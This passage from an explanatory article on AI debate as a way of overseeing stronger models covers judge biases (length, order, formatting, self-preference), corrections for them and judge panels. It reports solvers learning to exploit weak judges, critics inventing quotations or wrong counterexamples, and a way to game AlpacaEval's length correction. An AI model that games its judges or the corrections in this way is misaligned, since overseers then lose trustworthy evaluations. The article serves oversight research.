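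Training runs are expensive, so a team at Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated how likely a solution was to be correct after each exchange. The team then calculated what would happen if each debater submitted the best of n attempts.

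Suppose a solution has rank r out of N, where the solution the judge likes best has rank N. The chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. The team could therefore optimise the solver, the critic or both more strongly by raising n, without training anything.

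Its main results cover 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions to please the judge increased the judge's confidence but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this decline. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critique. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

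Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference to the accuracy of solutions. It should have helped if the critiques that most persuaded the judge were also the best at exposing wrong solutions. Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because its estimates became less precise as the selection became stricter. But stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually because they included a numerical counterexample.

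One of these counterexamples persuaded the judge with a wrong number. The question asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a network with several arms, and the solver's formula was wrong. One critique tested the formula on a network with two arms, each one step long, and got an average of 6 steps. This matched the formula, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A second critique used the same network but incorrectly gave the average as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to about zero.

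The true average is 5 steps. The first step always reaches one of the two ends, and reaching the other takes four more on average because each attempt takes two steps and succeeds half the time. The second critique was right that the formula failed, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word, without written reasoning, so it had little chance to check the figure. Here an exact but incorrect detail led the judge to the right verdict, but a similar detail could have counted against a correct solution.

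### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether anything checks the debaters' evidence. In the hidden-story debates, a debater can get more verified quotes only by finding real passages, and Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to do this. In the mathematics debates, nothing stopped the critic from inventing quotations, even though the solution it claimed to quote was in the transcript.

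Arnesen and colleagues' consultants also had verified quotes but still learned to repeat themselves, so the quotes were not enough by themselves. The researchers suggest that an opponent discourages this, because a baseless claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one and debaters have less to gain from making it.

But showing the judge two cases side by side does not always have this effect. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions to the same problem, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. The judge chose on grounds other than correctness, and neither solution pointed out flaws in the other.

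It is less clear whether the opponent also has to learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a fixed critic provided almost all the benefit. The amount of training may explain the difference. A debater that only chooses among its existing drafts cannot develop new tricks or carry them from one question to the next, but over a long training run, a solver might learn to exploit a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might start to matter at that point.

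Short training runs could also make a cue look more reliable than it is. Radhakrishnan reported results after 50 training steps, and Arnesen and colleagues used two rounds of training with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Even the accuracy of Kenton and colleagues' solver without a critic rose at first and then declined.

Length limits mattered most where the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues needed a limit to keep the critic from taking over, but found similar results with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. Khan and colleagues also limited speech length, so their results don't show what their debaters would have done without a limit.

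The judge's ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of ability, but they did not train their debaters. A judge above that level may still have biases that training can exploit, as Wells and colleagues' stronger judge did. The DeepMind team suggests in its post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something in the process prevents it.

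## Attempts to make judges rely less on cues

Developers can try to make judges rely less on a cue by hiding it, correcting for it afterwards, changing the judge, or using several judges. Many tests of these methods come from chatbot rankings, where a judge compares two answers to the same request and neither author can reply to the other, so the results may not carry over fully to debates.

### Hiding a cue or correcting for it

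Researchers can cancel the advantage of coming first by judging each debate twice, with the order of the sides reversed, and averaging the results. If a judge gives side A an 80% chance when A comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second, the average is 65%. This method requires twice as much judging.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested a stricter rule on five models. A verdict stood only if the judge reached it in both orders, and otherwise the result was a tie. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points, but this gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other models did not gain significantly. They had little order bias to remove. When Soumik showed them two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 4 points. The rule can still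 expose verdicts that change with the order.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove cues within the answers themselves, such as formatting. Soumik also gave the models pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text. The share of pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version was 76 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the plain one. For GPT-4o, the difference was 10 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five models.

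One way to make judges rely less on style is to rewrite both sides in the same style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes a test of this on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" or humorous style. The self-preference score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 8.4% to 5.9%. Some self-preference remained, possibly because the judges also recognised or preferred the content of their own answers.

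Rewriting each answer takes an extra model call and can change what the answer claims, as hedging did in the rewritten scientific papers. In a debate, a uniform style would also erase any honest difference in how sure the debaters were of each point.

### How a length correction works

A length correction leaves the answers alone and estimates how the judge would have voted if they had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed one for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. A language model judges each pair. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of the request, their formula is

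log-odds of winning = quality + φ × tanh(extra length)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing, so 0 means a 50% chance of winning. Extra length is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens large differences, so an enormous answer gains little more than a very long one. φ is how much the judge rewards length, estimated by a regression on many past verdicts.

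Suppose φ, the weight on length, is 0.8, a model's quality is −0.2, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length then adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, to the log-odds. The total is 0.41, which gives the model a 60% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero leaves log-odds of −0.2, which lowers the chance to 45%.

This correction is fair only if the extra length adds nothing of value. Suppose half of the length effect came from the extra evidence in longer answers, which a good judge should reward. The correction should then have removed only 0.30, leaving the model with a 53% chance of winning. Because it removes the whole effect, it ranks the better answer below the worse one. In a debate, this would hurt an honest debater who needed extra words to present a second relevant quote.

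Judges can sometimes tell useful length from padding by themselves. Soumik gave the five models pairs of answers in which one was nearly three times as long as the other, but which an unbiased judge should have rated equally good. Three models favoured the longer answers by 24 to 44 points, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter ones by 12 points. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a cut-off copy of the other, and all five models chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A correction that treated every preference for length as a bias would discount these correct choices too.

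The correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked the model to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. With the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking of models also became closer to the ranking based on Chatbot Arena users' votes, with the correlation rising from .94 to .98. The increase was not quite statistically significant (p = .07), and those users may have favoured long answers themselves.

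The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only strong ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression would attribute the poor results to length and predict that the model would do well at full length. With GPT-4's answers, this trick produced a corrected win rate of 25.9%, although the model won only 3.7% of the comparisons. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%.

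The regression can separate length from quality only if the data includes both long and short answers from the same model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If one debater always wrote 150 words and another always wrote 50, a correction could not separate the effect of the first debater's arguments on the judge from the effect of their length.

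Chatbot Arena, where people vote for one of two anonymous answers, adopted a similar correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted each model's rating for the length of its answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists. They measured the difference in length relative to the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that their method cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

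Arena later extended the correction to tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes. The new features were the number of emojis and a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. This correction has the same problem, because better answers may also be more positive. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking based on users' votes, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

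These corrections use existing judgements, but they need many of them. They are better suited to ranking debaters than to deciding a particular debate, because φ is an average and the extra words in any one speech may be padding or evidence. A word limit avoids the need for these statistics.

### Warnings, checklists and stronger judges

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add, since they take only a few sentences in a model's instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a warning to ignore persuasive language did not stop the solver from learning to exploit the judge when there was no critic. The warning may have slowed the solver's learning, but only a matching run without the warning could show whether it did.

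*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a direct test of warnings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had originally given their judges four instructions for assessing computer programs:

- trace the program through a worked example before deciding
- treat the author's defence of the program as biased
- reject a program only after finding a specific input on which it fails
- lean towards accepting the program when in doubt

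They then removed all four and had the judges assess the same programs again. Each score below is the average of how well a judge recognises correct programs and how well it recognises faulty ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Judge | What it read | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 0.81 | 0.82 |
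| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The instructions made the smaller Qwen judge less accurate in consultancy and had little effect on its accuracy in debates. Elasky and colleagues suspected that the demand for independent checks encouraged this judge to invent bugs in correct programs. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse in debates without the instructions, perhaps partly because it gave more verdicts in the wrong format. The share of its debate verdicts that were readable fell from over 99% to 87%. Because the team removed all four instructions together, it is unclear which of them mattered.

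Replacing the smaller Qwen judge with the larger one improved consultancy more than changing the instructions did, raising its score from 0.69 to 0.81. It made almost no difference in debates, perhaps because the critic already supplied what the smaller judge lacked. A larger judge costs more to run, and using one is no use once the debaters are stronger than any available judge.

Soumik found larger benefits from having judges reason step by step before choosing an answer. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 points, with no extra calls to the model. Soumik then added an order swap and a checklist on which the judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The combination raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at twice the number of calls. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve significantly.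 Agreement with people is an imperfect goal, since a judge could reach it by sharing their biases.

Developers can also train a judge on questions with known answers, which helped in Anthropic's early debate project. Training judges only to notice a suspicious style would probably help less, because spotting the altered side did not help people in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

### Getting the judge to check

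A judge who tests a claim has less need to consider how a debater phrased it. In Elasky and colleagues' main experiment, one model wrote a program or tried to solve a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could check the critic's claims, but it did not always do so.

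To measure this, the team had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking. The gain in the table is how much the judge's score rose from consultancy to debate, in hundredths.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
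| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three judges that kept checking after a critic joined in. The other two checked less and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Their critics were no better than these judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain by listening. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is a better classifier than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. Both conditions held or both failed in each of the five pairings, so the results cannot show how much each matters on its own. The first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 without the four instructions, because the instructions had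 been lowering its consultancy score.

One programming problem shows how useful checking can be. The task was to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given number s, where each point starts a branch containing itself and every point below it. The program rejected s only if s was too large or smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. A critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge tested this with a three-point tree whose branches have sizes 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 5, but the program would have accepted a total of 3, so the judge correctly changed its verdict.

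The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0, but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge wrote a neat table in which the program treated 0 as a special case and gave the right result. The program had no such special case, yet the judge was 99% confident in its verdict. A table of checks can itself be a misleading cue for anyone reading a judge's explanation.

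The first critique provided almost all the benefit. For the three judges that debate helped, removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. With the Gemini models, a judgement after one critique cost about $0.13 per puzzle, compared with $0.49 for a full debate and $0.22 for consultancy. These figures exclude the cost of producing the original answer.

Checking can backfire when the judge can check only a little. In a 2026 forum experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented worlds three times. The judge could not see the descriptions of the worlds, but it could query another model about whether they supported a claim, and that model returned yes, no or not addressed.

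| Questions the judge could ask | Larger judge (70B) chose the wrong side | Smaller judge (8B) chose the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but the sample was only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would make no mistakes in a sample that size about one time in seven.

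When checking led the larger judge astray, this was usually because of a wrong or misleading answer about something the honest side had said. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid, but not whether anyone disputed it. The model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made a sound claim look false. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side and took this as support for that side's whole case.

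A confirmed claim deserves little weight. Suppose an honest debater makes 11 true claims, while a dishonest one makes ten true claims and one false claim that decides the question. A judge picks one of the debaters at random and checks one of their claims, also at random. The honest debater's claim will always pass, and the dishonest debater's will pass ten times out of 11. A pass should therefore raise the judge's confidence that the debater is honest from 50% to about 52%. A failed check is stronger evidence, but less so if the checker makes mistakes. With a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, about 27% of rejected claims will come from the honest debater.

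In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the critic directed judges to a claim that could settle the question, and the judges had everything they needed to test it. Verified quotes provide only part of this help, because they can be irrelevant.

Many errors also have nothing to do with false facts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. Only one of those debates was impossible to judge without verified outside information. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this. In two others, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge's focus to only part of the question.

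### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote can cancel some of them. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote among three judges will be right 65% of the time, among seven 71%, and among 101 about 98%.

A majority vote does not remove errors that judges share. Suppose that in 30% of debates, a clever speech fools every judge. In the rest, each judge is independently right 86% of the time, so each judge's overall accuracy is about 60%. A majority of three judges will be right 66% of the time and a majority of seven 69% of the time, but adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 70%. Voting can even strengthen a shared bias. If three judges each independently have a 60% chance of choosing a long but wrong speech, the majority has a 65% chance of choosing it.

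Carro and colleagues tested panels in their 2026 study, which included 507 people across five experiments. The debates covered scientific topics such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and then answered again.

| How people reached a verdict | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
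|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three judges, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting adds up the confidence on each side, so one judge at 90 can outvote two at 40. Both kinds of voting improved significantly after the debate, as did single judges. The panels' rise of nearly 20 points measures the effect of the debates, not of voting, because the pre-debate figures also came from votes.

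A fairer comparison is between panels and individuals after the debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled people from two of the experiments, individuals were right about 61% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 66% of the time, but the actual majorities were right 62.5% of the time. The gap is consistent with judges sharing some errors, but with only 72 panels, the true figure could be about 11 points higher or lower. The panels added no cost to the experiment because they were formed afterwards from people who had read the same debate, whereas a developer would have to pay three people for every verdict.

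Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion with two language models raised people's accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are more often right, as they were in these debates. Keeping only judgements with confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded 72% of the judgements. But consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, so weighting votes could give misleading results there.

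Panels of language models gained less. Carro and colleagues gave each model judge a true or false belief about the general topic, which is why accuracy started near 50%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting, but neither change was significant. Using seven copies instead of three did not reliably help. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and the majority in each panel shared the same assigned belief.

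Different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, and needed three times as many model runs. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found some benefit from variety when models discussed a debate. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The debate itself had slightly lowered the varied panels' accuracy, so they finished only three points above their accuracy before the debate. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and in the varied panels the reverse was true. The judges in the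 varied panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. The researchers did not test voting in varied panels, where independent errors would matter most.
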